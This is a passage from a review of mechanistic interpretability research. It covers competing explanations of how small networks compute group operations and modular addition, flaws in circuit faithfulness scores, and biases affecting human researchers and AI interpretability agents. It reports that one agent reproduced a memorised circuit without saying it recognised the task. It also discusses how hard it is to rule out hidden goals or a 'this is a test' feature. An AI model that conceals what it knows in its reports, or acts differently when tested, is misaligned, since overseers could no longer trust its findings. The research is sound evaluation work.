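To check how common such neurons are, Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five items and 100 on six. For each neuron input *f* and each subgroup *H*, they compared the variance within the cosets to the total variance:

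$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{gH} \operatorname{Var}\left[f|_{gH}\right]}{\operatorname{Var}[f]}$$

where the sum runs over all cosets *gH*. A value of 0 means that the input is constant on each coset. For more than 99.2 per cent of neurons, the best subgroup gave a value below 1, and for the vast majority of these it was below one in a million. Since they searched all 156 subgroups for five items and 1,455 for six, a value slightly below 1 could be luck, but one in a million could not.

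Ablation suggested that these neurons produce the networks' answers. Removing all neurons with a value of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-item networks, and accuracy fell to 99 and 98 per cent in the other two. With a much stricter threshold of 10<sup>−5</sup>, the median network lost 24 of its 128 neurons but still answered every problem correctly.

The test that seemed to separate the two accounts replaced every ReLU with an absolute value. A neuron that used the absolute value of its summed inputs would output 2 in both odd cases in the table and no longer need a partner. The coset account therefore implies that the change should help the network, even though the network never trained with it. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. Stander and colleagues called this a very strange property that the matrix account does not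 predict.

### Why the earlier evidence fitted both accounts

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence would look the same if the network used cosets. The output scores are one example. For the standard representation, the trace for a permutation is the number of items it leaves in place, minus 1. If the right answer is the order 3-1-2-5-4 and the candidate is 3-1-2-4-5, the two orders agree in three places, so the trace is 2. The right answer agrees with itself in all five places, so its trace is 4. A network that never multiplies matrices could instead count how many statements of the form "this item is in this place" are true of both the right answer and the candidate. Its counts would be 3 and 5, which are the same scores plus 1. The match between scores and traces therefore doesn't show whether the network computes traces or just counts these statements.

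The input weights are ambiguous for a similar reason. A function that is constant on the cosets of a suitable subgroup consists of patterns from only a few representations, so a neuron that tracks cosets will appear to store the entries of matrices. The ablations are ambiguous too, because both accounts identify largely the same neurons and predict that the network will fail without them. Only the claim that neurons multiply matrices is specific to the earlier account, and Stander and colleagues found no evidence for it except in the case of the sign representation.

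The output weights also support the coset explanation. Neurons that tracked the same coset had output weights with an average correlation of 81.4 per cent. Between neurons that tracked different but closely related subgroups, the average was −0.2 per cent, even though such neurons often share a representation. The network therefore seems to handle cosets as units, and these correlations would be hard to explain if it handled representations as units instead.

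### A control without cosets

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that perform addition modulo 53. These networks cannot track exact cosets. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, and neither gives useful cosets.

| Change to the network | Permutations of five items (Stander and colleagues): accuracy, loss | Addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues): accuracy, loss |
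|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99%, 0.00000197 | 99.55%, 0.0711 |
| Swap the left and right input weights | 1%, 4.76 | 3.85%, 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of the left inputs only | 0%, 22.39 | 0%, 17.2 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100%, 0.00000197 | 99.69%, 0.0663 |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100%, 3.69 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 99.88%, 0.0045 |

Every change had the same kind of effect in both groups, including the absolute value. Wu and colleagues explain this by splitting the ReLU into two parts:

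$$\operatorname{ReLU}(x) = \frac{x}{2} + \frac{|x|}{2}$$

In the circuit they propose, the *x*/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons, leaving only |*x*|/2. Using |*x*| instead roughly doubles the network's scores. If a network already gets nearly every answer right, doubling its scores makes it more confident and lowers its loss, so the improvement isn't evidence for cosets in particular. Stander and colleagues tested a real prediction of their account, but they had no case where the account was known to be false, so they couldn't see that other mechanisms predict the same result.

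Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons combine. They found that each network learns a small set of vectors, 𝓑, that the representation's matrices rearrange among themselves. For the standard representation of five items, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, *b* and *b′*, and the neurons together give the answer *z* to the problem *x*, *y* the score

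$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b' \in \mathcal{B}} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b' \;\operatorname{ReLU}\!\left[a^\top (b - b')\right]$$

where *a* is a fixed vector. For the right answer, *z* = *xy*, the matrix in the middle is the identity. The product *b*<sup>⊤</sup>*b′* is then largest when *b* and *b′* are the same vector, but for those pairs the ReLU is zero, so the large products cost nothing. For a wrong answer, the matrix moves some vectors onto others. Large products then appear in pairs where the ReLU can be positive, and the network subtracts them from the score.

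A single neuron in this circuit has both properties found earlier, since its inputs are a combination of the entries of one representation and are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties must have the form they describe.

Their account also explains why networks learn one of the five-item group's two representations with 4 × 4 matrices far more often than the other, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The more common one needs a set of only 5 vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and at least 100 neurons.

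To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a given network without trying every problem. A good account lets the program take shortcuts and still guarantee an accuracy close to the real one. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. The program based on their own account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every problem. The program based on the coset account guaranteed 0 per cent for all 100. Wu and colleagues caution that this is weak evidence against the coset account, because the program made pessimistic assumptions wherever that account left details unspecified.

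The guarantees also exposed gaps in their own account. In 45 of the 100 networks, they found by inspection that the fixed vector varied between neurons or that some pairs of vectors were missing. All 100 networks had both properties the earlier teams had described, so a researcher checking only for those would have called every network explained.

The signature and role claims therefore held up well in this case. The representations were present, and the networks depended on the neurons that contained them. The mechanism claim, that the neurons multiply matrices, was wrong, and the evidence for it came mostly from reading values out of the activations.

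### Clocks, pizzas and a common description

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks similar in structure to the one in which Nanda and colleagues had found the clock, and reported that they tended to use a different algorithm for modular addition, the "pizza". Whether a network learned the clock or the pizza changed sharply with its width and with how much it used attention. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

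The clock multiplies sines and cosines, whereas the pizza begins by adding them. The sum of two points on a circle is

$$(\cos A + \cos B,\; \sin A + \sin B) = 2\cos\!\left(\frac{A-B}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{A+B}{2},\; \sin\frac{A+B}{2}\right)$$

The direction of the resulting point depends on *A* + *B*, as required, but its distance from the centre depends on *A* − *B*. Wu and colleagues note that this unwanted factor carries over into the output. Each answer's clock score is multiplied by |cos((*A* − *B*)/2)|. For 8 + 6 on the 12-hour clock, the factor is 0.87 and does little harm. For 8 + 2, the two points are opposite each other, so the factor is 0 and all answers tie. The network has to rely on its other circles for such sums.

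The clock and the pizza use the same circles and lead to similar output scores, so periodic weights and a good fit to cosines can't distinguish them on their own. They differ in which sums are hardest for the network. Predicting the network's mistakes therefore requires knowing which one it uses, but checking whether it has memorised the answers does not.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the known solutions are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem says, for example, that if a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, it must be 5. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors the way 12 can be split into 3 and 4, but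 a neuron can respond to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, which they call an approximate coset. Each neuron narrows the answer down a little, and several together identify it.

At this level the accounts largely agree, since clocks, pizzas and cosets all combine several ambiguous clues until only one answer fits. This also complicates the control by Wu and colleagues, because addition modulo 53 rules out exact cosets but not approximate ones. But their explanation of the absolute-value result doesn't depend on cosets, so that result still isn't evidence for cosets. The abstract description may well be what recurs across networks, and it would be a safer catalogue entry than either the clock or the pizza. However, it predicts less about any particular network, and a researcher who wants to edit the network's weights still has to find out which version it uses.

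### Addition in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) concluded that three medium-sized language models use a form of the clock to add, even though the models learned from ordinary text, where 8 + 6 is 14 and sums don't wrap round at 12. They found that the models represent a number as a helix, which combines circular components with a straight one for the number's overall size. One circular component, for example, repeats every 10 numbers and so tracks the last digit. They propose that the model turns the helices for *a* and *b* into a helix for *a* + *b* and reads the answer from it.

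Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They found that many individual neurons in the circuit for arithmetic respond to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers lying within a certain range. Each neuron raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern. They call this a "bag of heuristics", in which no single neuron is reliable but many acting together produce most of the model's accuracy.

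The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 4 is a heuristic, but it also picks out one point on a circle that repeats every 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly describe how the model represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe how individual neurons influence the answer. They disagree about what happens between representing the numbers and producing the answer. The clock requires the model to build a representation of the whole sum, whereas a bag of heuristics can produce the answer without one.

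Both teams intervened on their models rather than relying on correlations alone. But Kantamneni and Tegmark did not establish exactly how the models turn two helices into a third, the same step that Chughtai and colleagues left unexplained for permutations. There is therefore better evidence that these models represent numbers with periodic components than that they add with a clock algorithm. Given the dispute over permutations, it would be rash to infer the algorithm from the representation.

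### Why standard tests may not decide

Stander and colleagues agreed with Chughtai and colleagues about which neurons matter but disagreed about what those neurons do. A faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit, run on its own, reproduces the full model's behaviour. The score depends on which components and connections the circuit includes, so two explanations with the same ones get the same score, even if they differ on how those components work.

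In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined how general this problem is. They trained very small networks on logical functions so that they could list and check every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't help, because several algorithms matched the network's internal states, and one algorithm could match them in more than one place. These networks are far simpler than a language model, and a larger network may limit the possible explanations in ways that a tiny one does not. Still, the study shows that more than one explanation can meet the usual criteria.

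Faithfulness scores can also favour the wrong choice of components. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size for the same task. They asked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was also the one that more often gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. Their main score compares the probabilities that the full model, *M*, and the circuit, *S*, assign to each possible output *y*:

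$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y p_M(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_M(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A perfect match scores 0, and larger differences give more negative scores. The average is over prompts, *x*.

The circuits came from four automated methods and covered four tasks, including the Mary-and-John task. Such methods often find different circuits, so researchers need a way to choose between them. When Geng and colleagues filled in the missing parts of the model with activations from other prompts, the worse circuit scored better in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. In those pairs, the circuit that scored better matched the full model's answers about 1 to 2 percentage points less often on average, so most of these mistakes were small.

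The mistakes were more frequent when the researchers filled the missing parts with zeros. Pooled across the methods, the score ranked the worse circuit first in 41.2 per cent of pairs with zeros, compared with 18.0 per cent with activations from other prompts. For one method, the average shortfall with zeros was nearly 12 points.

Some of this may come from the choice of measure. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 52 per cent and "John" 48. A circuit that gives them 49 and 51 is very close to the model but ranks the other name first. A circuit that gives them 90 and 10 ranks the right name first, but its probabilities are much further from the model's. Geng and colleagues would count the second circuit as better on this prompt, while the first would get the better faithfulness score, and it isn't obvious that the score is mistaken. This explanation works less well for the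 larger losses, which involve many prompts.

Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the replaced activations, which change the inputs that the remaining components receive. They tested this on 100 wrongly ranked pairs by restoring some of the full model's original signals, without changing either circuit. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, both on the prompts used to search for a repair and on new ones. Each search allowed up to 50 attempts, so some reversals may be due to chance, but the result supports their explanation for most of the pairs they selected.

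They also scored the published circuits for the four tasks. The circuit for the Mary-and-John task agreed with the full model on 99 per cent of new prompts. The published circuit for completing a Python function's documentation, in a four-layer attention-only model, agreed on only 34 per cent, and some of the automated methods found circuits of the same size that agreed slightly more often. So a catalogue entry can be a poor account even of the model it came from. But a circuit that agrees more often is not necessarily closer to the real mechanism because, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, their comparison covers only the model's answers, not how it reaches them.

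## How do expectations shape what researchers and AI agents find?

When two explanations pass the same tests, as the matrix and coset accounts of group multiplication largely did, a researcher may well settle on whichever came to mind first. A catalogue often supplies that first idea. It can bias a search by leading researchers to the parts of a model they have tools for, influencing their choice of prompts, encouraging them to stop once something matches, and making an unclear result look like a known type. AI agents that run interpretability experiments have made these biases easier to measure, because researchers can rerun an agent on the same circuit, corrupt its data or hide the list of known roles from it.

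### Looking where the tools work

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that people study single neurons partly because nobody can picture a network's thousands of dimensions, whereas one neuron is easy to plot and name. Their main example is class selectivity, a measure of how much a neuron's response differs between classes of input, such as dogs and cars. If a network relied mainly on selective neurons, removing them should hurt its performance more than removing other neurons. Several studies they review found a weak effect or none. In one language model, removing a neuron known for tracking sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) barely affected the model's ability to detect it. A study of other language models, however, found that neurons selective for linguistic features mattered more than less selective ones.

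Ablation can only show what happens when a network loses a neuron it learned to use. To test whether networks need selective neurons at all, Leavitt and Morcos trained some networks with a penalty on class selectivity. These networks performed well with little class selectivity, and reducing it sometimes improved their performance. The result is stronger evidence against class selectivity as a measure of a neuron's importance than against feature detectors in general. A curve detector responds to curves in both dogs and cars, so it would probably score low on class selectivity even if the network relied on it heavily.

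One suggested countermeasure is to compare the convenient hypothesis with a less convenient one. A researcher who thinks that single neurons detect curves would ablate those neurons, then separately remove a direction that represents curves across many neurons. If removing the direction does more damage, the network relies more on the combination. Someone working from a list of known heads can similarly ablate components that match no entry and compare the damage with that from ablating the listed heads.

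### Choosing prompts that suit the template

When researchers inspect examples by eye, they can easily pick the ones that fit their expectations, and Leavitt and Morcos point out that they can do this unintentionally. They compare it to a Rorschach test, in which people interpret inkblots according to what is already on their minds. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed more than 300 works and called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They worry that it makes methods look better than they are and steers the field towards methods that can explain only simple processes. They want researchers to test their methods on neurons and subtasks chosen at random or for their difficulty, and to report how often the methods fail.

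Both papers accept that a clear example is a good way to convey an idea. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) partly defends mechanistic research, arguing that it makes falsifiable claims more often than other interpretability work. But it adds that a claim useful for debugging needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for failure. It says structural limits prevent current methods from meeting these requirements. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends the field more broadly and doesn't discuss cherry-picking. Potts hopes the field will stay "creative, chaotic", but also wants more work on problems that matter and less on toy ones.

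Cherry-picking does little harm when the claim is only that something exists. Finding curve detectors in one network shows that networks can contain them, no matter how the researchers chose where to look. But people will use a catalogue entry to predict what a component does in a new model, so they need to know how often the description holds.

One attention head in Pythia-160M shows how much expectations can matter. Tigges and colleagues had labelled it a previous-token head in their analysis of the Mary-and-John task. When an AI agent studied the same head for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, its experiments did not consistently show that pattern. The researchers then tested the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large text collection, and found that it attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases.

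That is still far more often than chance would predict in all but very short passages, and the head may do its documented job in the Mary-and-John sentences. But the label seems to describe what the head does in general, and anyone using it to predict the head's strongest attention in ordinary text would be wrong more than half the time. Testing the head on text that nobody chose for the purpose, and publishing the percentage with the label, would prevent this mistake.

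### Stopping at the first match

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues built a benchmark from 84 small transformers with 163 labelled components. Other researchers had trained each transformer to follow a short program, such as one that flags spam words, so a reader can tell the correct role of every component from the program. An agent receives five input-output examples and a list of the circuit's components, and has to explain each component and work out what the whole circuit does. Khan and colleagues left out two Mary-and-John circuits because agents might already know the answers.

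Khan and colleagues' own agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, and then writes and runs a causal test. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times. The researchers compared HyVE on 31 of the tasks with Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same language model and received the same information but was free to use any method. Claude Code ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the transformer.

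Claude Code identified the overall task about 77 per cent of the time, as often as HyVE did, but it did worse on the individual components. Scoring only the task descriptions would not have revealed that about half of them had no causal test behind them.

An agent can also stop after testing only part of its hypothesis. For the spam task, one agent proposed that a component finds spam by combining information from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the component at the positions of spam words and see whether performance fell. That would show whether the component matters for spotting spam, but not whether it combines information from earlier tokens. The component actually checks each token separately. Ablating a suspected induction head has the same limit, because it tests the claim about the head's role but not the claim about its mechanism.

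Khan and colleagues tried HyVE with four language models. For 17 components, human raters also scored how well the planned tests checked the hypotheses.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components assigned the right type of role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
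| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

An agent that always chose the most common of the five role types would have been right for 44 per cent of the components, so the descriptions are a better guide to how much the agents understood.

All three proprietary models were better at proposing hypotheses than at planning tests. The raters also judged whether each hypothesis followed from what the agent had observed, and these models averaged 1.94 out of 2. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests of the three but often failed to write code that ran. This evidence is limited because it covers only 17 components, and a hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be false. When agents skipped the tests altogether, the share of tasks they identified fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

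As a further safeguard, HyVE receives the list of role types only after it has finished forming and testing hypotheses, so it can't begin by choosing a label. Human researchers could do the same. Khan and colleagues tested HyVE without the observation stage and without the validation stage, but neither experiment measured the benefit of withholding the list.

### Reading unclear results as a known type

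Leavitt and Morcos describe how expectations shaped researchers' reading of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its decision. When researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, many methods produced nearly the same maps as before. The maps also often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People find edges meaningful, so a map that outlined a cat looked like a sensible explanation even if it depended little on what the network had learned.

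Researchers can guard against finding only what they expect by applying the same method to a model that can't contain the mechanism. For a known type of attention head, a researcher could score every head in an untrained copy of the model and note the highest score. If a head in the trained model scores only slightly higher, that is poor evidence that it has the signature of that type.

Khan and colleagues saw a similar mistake when they used HyVE to study ten components of Llama-3-8B involved in adding three numbers. Some looked important under the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into token predictions, because their outputs pointed to the right answer. But intervening on them had little effect on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the ten correctly and the other two partly correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it treated a component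 whose output matched the answer as a cause of it. Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark by a narrow margin, so good results on small artificial circuits may not hold for a model trained on ordinary text. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models.

Published labels can also be too broad, covering components that reliably do what the label describes and others that usually don't. Earlier researchers had described a circuit in Llama-7B that tracks which object is in which box, and labelled 40 of its heads "value fetchers", which find the object in the requested box and copy it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* checked these heads on 500 examples. Only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the examples. One head did so in 17 per cent, and its output favoured a wrong object in 66 per cent. Many of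 the others probably still contribute, because patching a head rarely raised the probability of the right answer by even one percentage point.

Blind rating can reduce this bias. In Khan and colleagues' study, two people rated the agents' descriptions in random order, without knowing which language model had written each one. A team labelling attention heads could mix its candidates with randomly chosen heads from the same layers, then ask someone who doesn't know which are which to describe the attention patterns.

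### An agent that already knew the circuit

Blinding is harder when the investigator has memorised the published answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, researchers asked an agent that used the language model Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components in six published circuit analyses. Two covered the Mary-and-John task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The others covered completing a date range, forming acronyms, naming an object's colour and tracking objects in boxes.

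For each task, the agent received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components. It could inspect attention patterns, use the logit lens and patch activations. After each round of experiments, it had to propose several hypotheses and design tests for them. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. It then grouped the components by role, and GPT-5 judged which published descriptions each explanation matched.

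The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, though usually not perfectly. But a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments, did about as well. The agent had also tested its ideas on new prompts, for example by changing the verb or replacing the people with companies, but those tests didn't count toward its score.

When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it experiments or web access, it listed the layer and number of every name-mover, S-inhibition, previous-token and induction head in GPT-2 small. It also added two duplicate-token heads that were not in the published list. GPT-5's answer was less accurate, describing one of the negative name movers as lowering the score of "John" when that head lowers the score of "Mary".

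During the experiments, Claude didn't say that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations didn't use the published terms, and some were wrong even though it could recite the correct explanations. A reader of its reports would have had little reason to suspect that it knew the circuit.

Guessing was a problem as well as memorisation. Asked several times about the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude said each time that it didn't know the published findings, but it often guessed an algorithm broadly like the published one, in which the model links each object to its box, finds the box in the question and retrieves the object. Almost any system that solves the task would have to do something similar.

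A match with the published explanation is therefore weak evidence that an agent worked the answer out. Bayes' rule shows how weak:

$$\frac{P(\text{worked out} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{guessed} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{worked out})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{guessed})} \times \frac{P(\text{worked out})}{P(\text{guessed})}$$

Suppose an agent that worked out the answer would match the published account 90 per cent of the time, and one that guessed would match it 60 per cent of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that the agent worked out the answer by only 1.5, so someone who began with even odds should end up 60 per cent confident that it did.

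### Scrambling the results

To see whether Claude was using its experiments or its memory, the researchers corrupted the results of the Mary-and-John experiments before showing them to it. They shuffled the numbers that each tool returned and mixed them with the real ones:

$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{original} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled}$$

At α = 0 Claude saw the real results, and at α = 1 it saw only shuffled ones. Both the agent and the simpler system got much worse once α rose above 0.7. Memory therefore can't explain all of their performance, since an agent that relied on memory alone should have done equally well at every level. Below 0.7 their performance fell only slightly. They may have filled the gaps from memory, found the real pattern in the noise, or both.

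The second explanation is quite plausible. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary". At α = 0.7, the corrupted result still has at least 0.24 on "Mary", but about 0.56 on some random token. In a single prompt, the random token looks more important. But if each prompt has its own shuffle, the false peak falls in a different place each time while the smaller peak on the correct name recurs, so an agent that compares ten prompts could still find it.

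The drop at high noise is ambiguous too. An agent that remembers the published circuit might rely on that memory until shuffled results contradict it. A stricter test would use a circuit whose description the agent can't have seen, as most of the benchmark by Khan and colleagues does. For a well-known model, researchers could renumber the heads within each layer, which doesn't change the model's output. The agent could still recognise the task, but it couldn't recall a head's role from its number.

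The researchers also tried an evaluation that uses no published labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swapped the weights of every pair of heads in a circuit and calculated a silhouette score for each way of grouping the heads. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them.

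For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups of heads scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. For the colour task, the published groups scored 0.02, about the same as the agent's. These scores are useful for checking whether heads belong together, but they can't show whether a group's name is right.

### Two precedents from other sciences

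Structural biologists face a similar problem when they average thousands of very noisy microscope images of a molecule. They first have to line the images up, often by shifting and rotating each one to fit a reference picture. If the images contain only noise and the reference is a photograph of Einstein, the average looks like Einstein. Richard Henderson (2013) warned of this effect, known as "Einstein from noise", in *Avoiding the pitfalls of single particle cryo-electron microscopy*.

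A two-pixel image shows why. Suppose the reference is bright on the left and dark on the right, and each image is two random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Aligning an image means flipping it whenever that improves the fit, so the larger number always ends up on the left. The average of the aligned images is then about 0.56 on the left and −0.56 on the right, even though the original images contained no pattern.

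Choosing heads by how well they fit a template carries the same risk. Xu's name-mover-like heads were the five in each model that attended most to "Mary", and every model has a top five, even if it has no name movers. Citing the attention patterns used to select the heads as evidence for the label is therefore partly circular. Measuring the chosen heads again on new prompts avoids this.

The comparison with averaging images fails for heads with very high scores. If a head gives 90 per cent of its attention to the right token across many random sequences, chance doesn't explain the score, even if the head was picked as the best of a few hundred. Researchers can also test a head's causal role by ablating it, and averaging images has no equivalent test.

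The other precedent is the spread of wrong labels in enzyme databases. Biologists usually infer what a newly sequenced enzyme does from its similarity to enzymes that are already labelled, so a wrong label can pass from one database entry to the next. Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked 37 families of enzymes in four databases. The error rate was close to zero for most families in the database that experts curate by hand. In the other three, average error rates ranged from 5 to 63 per cent across the larger groups to which the families belong. Most of the errors were labels that went beyond the evidence.

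Researchers label attention heads in much the same way when they find a familiar pattern in a new model and reuse the name from GPT-2 small. Similarity is arguably weaker evidence for heads than for enzymes, because related enzymes inherited their structure from a common ancestor, which separately trained models don't have. But ablating a head takes far less work than testing an enzyme in a laboratory, so mistakes are easier to correct. Interpretability also has no central database that passes labels on automatically, although an agent that has memorised the Mary-and-John circuit could apply that circuit's labels to every model it examines.

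## What can a search from the catalogue miss, and why does that matter for safety?

A catalogue search can show that a new model contains certain mechanisms. If it finds induction heads, successor heads and name movers, the researcher still knows nothing about the heads that matched no entry. People who ask whether a model is safe usually want to know that it lacks something, such as a hidden goal, and the search can't establish that no matter how many heads it recognises.

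*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of a claim safety researchers would like to be able to make. This claim covers the worst case, including inputs nobody has tried, whereas machine learning researchers normally measure average performance over a known range of inputs.

A search that finds nothing harmful is some evidence that a model has no harmful mechanism, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has such a mechanism, and the search would detect it 30 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers the researcher's estimate only to about 7 per cent. If the search would detect it 95 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to about 0.6 per cent. The catalogue's best-known entries cover copying,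 counting and detecting edges, so a scan for them is much closer to the 30 per cent search, and its detection rate is probably even lower.

### Listing every feature

The AI safety company Conjecture described a more ambitious approach in *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), a summary of discussions between researchers at several organisations. If researchers could list every feature that a network represents, they could check that none of them breaks a given rule. A stronger version would also cover circuits, so researchers could check, for instance, that no feature for "this is a test" feeds into a circuit that affects whether the model follows instructions. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hoped that such lists would allow "enumerative safety". Olah, who works there, called the idea vague and highly speculative.

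A search can miss anything the catalogue leaves out, and current catalogues are incomplete. Paulo and Belrose showed that changing only the random seed changes which features an autoencoder finds. The features that differ between seeds seem to have little effect on ordinary text, but the same might be true of a dangerous feature that is rarely active.

Conjecture suggested that researchers could check a random sample of the features instead of all of them. This works for estimating how common harmful features are, but not for ruling them out. If a researcher checks 1,000 random features and finds no harmful ones, the true share could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, or almost 400 harmful features in a dictionary of 131,000.

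Untangling superposition would not be enough either. A network could use the same direction for different things depending on how strongly it is active, contrary to the usual assumption that a feature is a direction, so an interpretation that holds in one context would fail in another. Conjecture also mentions representations that nobody yet knows how to recognise, and the possibility that parts of a network are dense mixtures of correlations that don't break down into anything a person could understand. Most of the researchers it consulted expected large transformers to fall somewhere between clean features and these mixtures.

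A complete list might also be too long to read. Olah hoped that features would form families, such as neurons for a given word in a given language, so that people could understand a whole family at once. An AI system could also read the list, but then people would have to trust that system. If it shared a flaw with the model under study, both could fail together.

### How much of a model has a label?

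GPT-2 small is probably the most closely studied language model, so it is a good place to check how much the catalogue covers. The 26 heads in the Mary-and-John circuit make up 18 per cent of its 144 heads, and other studies have added more labels. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, ranked all 144 by how far each departs from its own average behaviour. Of the top 20, eight had roles that earlier work had documented or a standard test could identify. The researchers proposed labels for another nine and left three unexplained.

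These 20 heads are not a random sample, so the labelled share of the whole model could be higher or lower than 40 per cent. The share also depends on what counts as a label. One of the three unexplained heads already had a tentative label from a 2024 survey, which Adler and colleagues did not consider reliable. A label also rarely covers everything a head does. Someone who had studied only the Mary-and-John task would not know that one of the name movers also moves letters when the model forms acronyms.

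Coverage can also mean the share of a model's behaviour that researchers can explain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how features influenced one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one prompt at a time. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Since they chose the prompts, the figure for ordinary use could well be lower.

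Feature dictionaries appear to do much better. The shared dictionary in *One Adapter Pair per Model* left only 13 to 15 per cent of the variation in four models' activations unexplained. But the size of the unexplained share is a poor guide to its importance, as a discovery from July 2026 shows.

### A structure that no entry described

At Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps a small set of concepts in a form that it can put into words and use for several purposes. They found it with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, the lens is a matrix of average effects:

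$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the model's list of numbers at layer ℓ and position *t*. The derivative measures how a small change to that list would alter the final layer's list at the same position or a later one. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts, which separates the model's general readiness to output something from what it is about to output in one particular text. Combining the resulting matrix with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. If the direction for "spider" is active, the model is more likely to output "spider" at some point.

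The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions. About 25 directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model activates the direction for "spider" before it answers 8. When the researchers swapped this direction for the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

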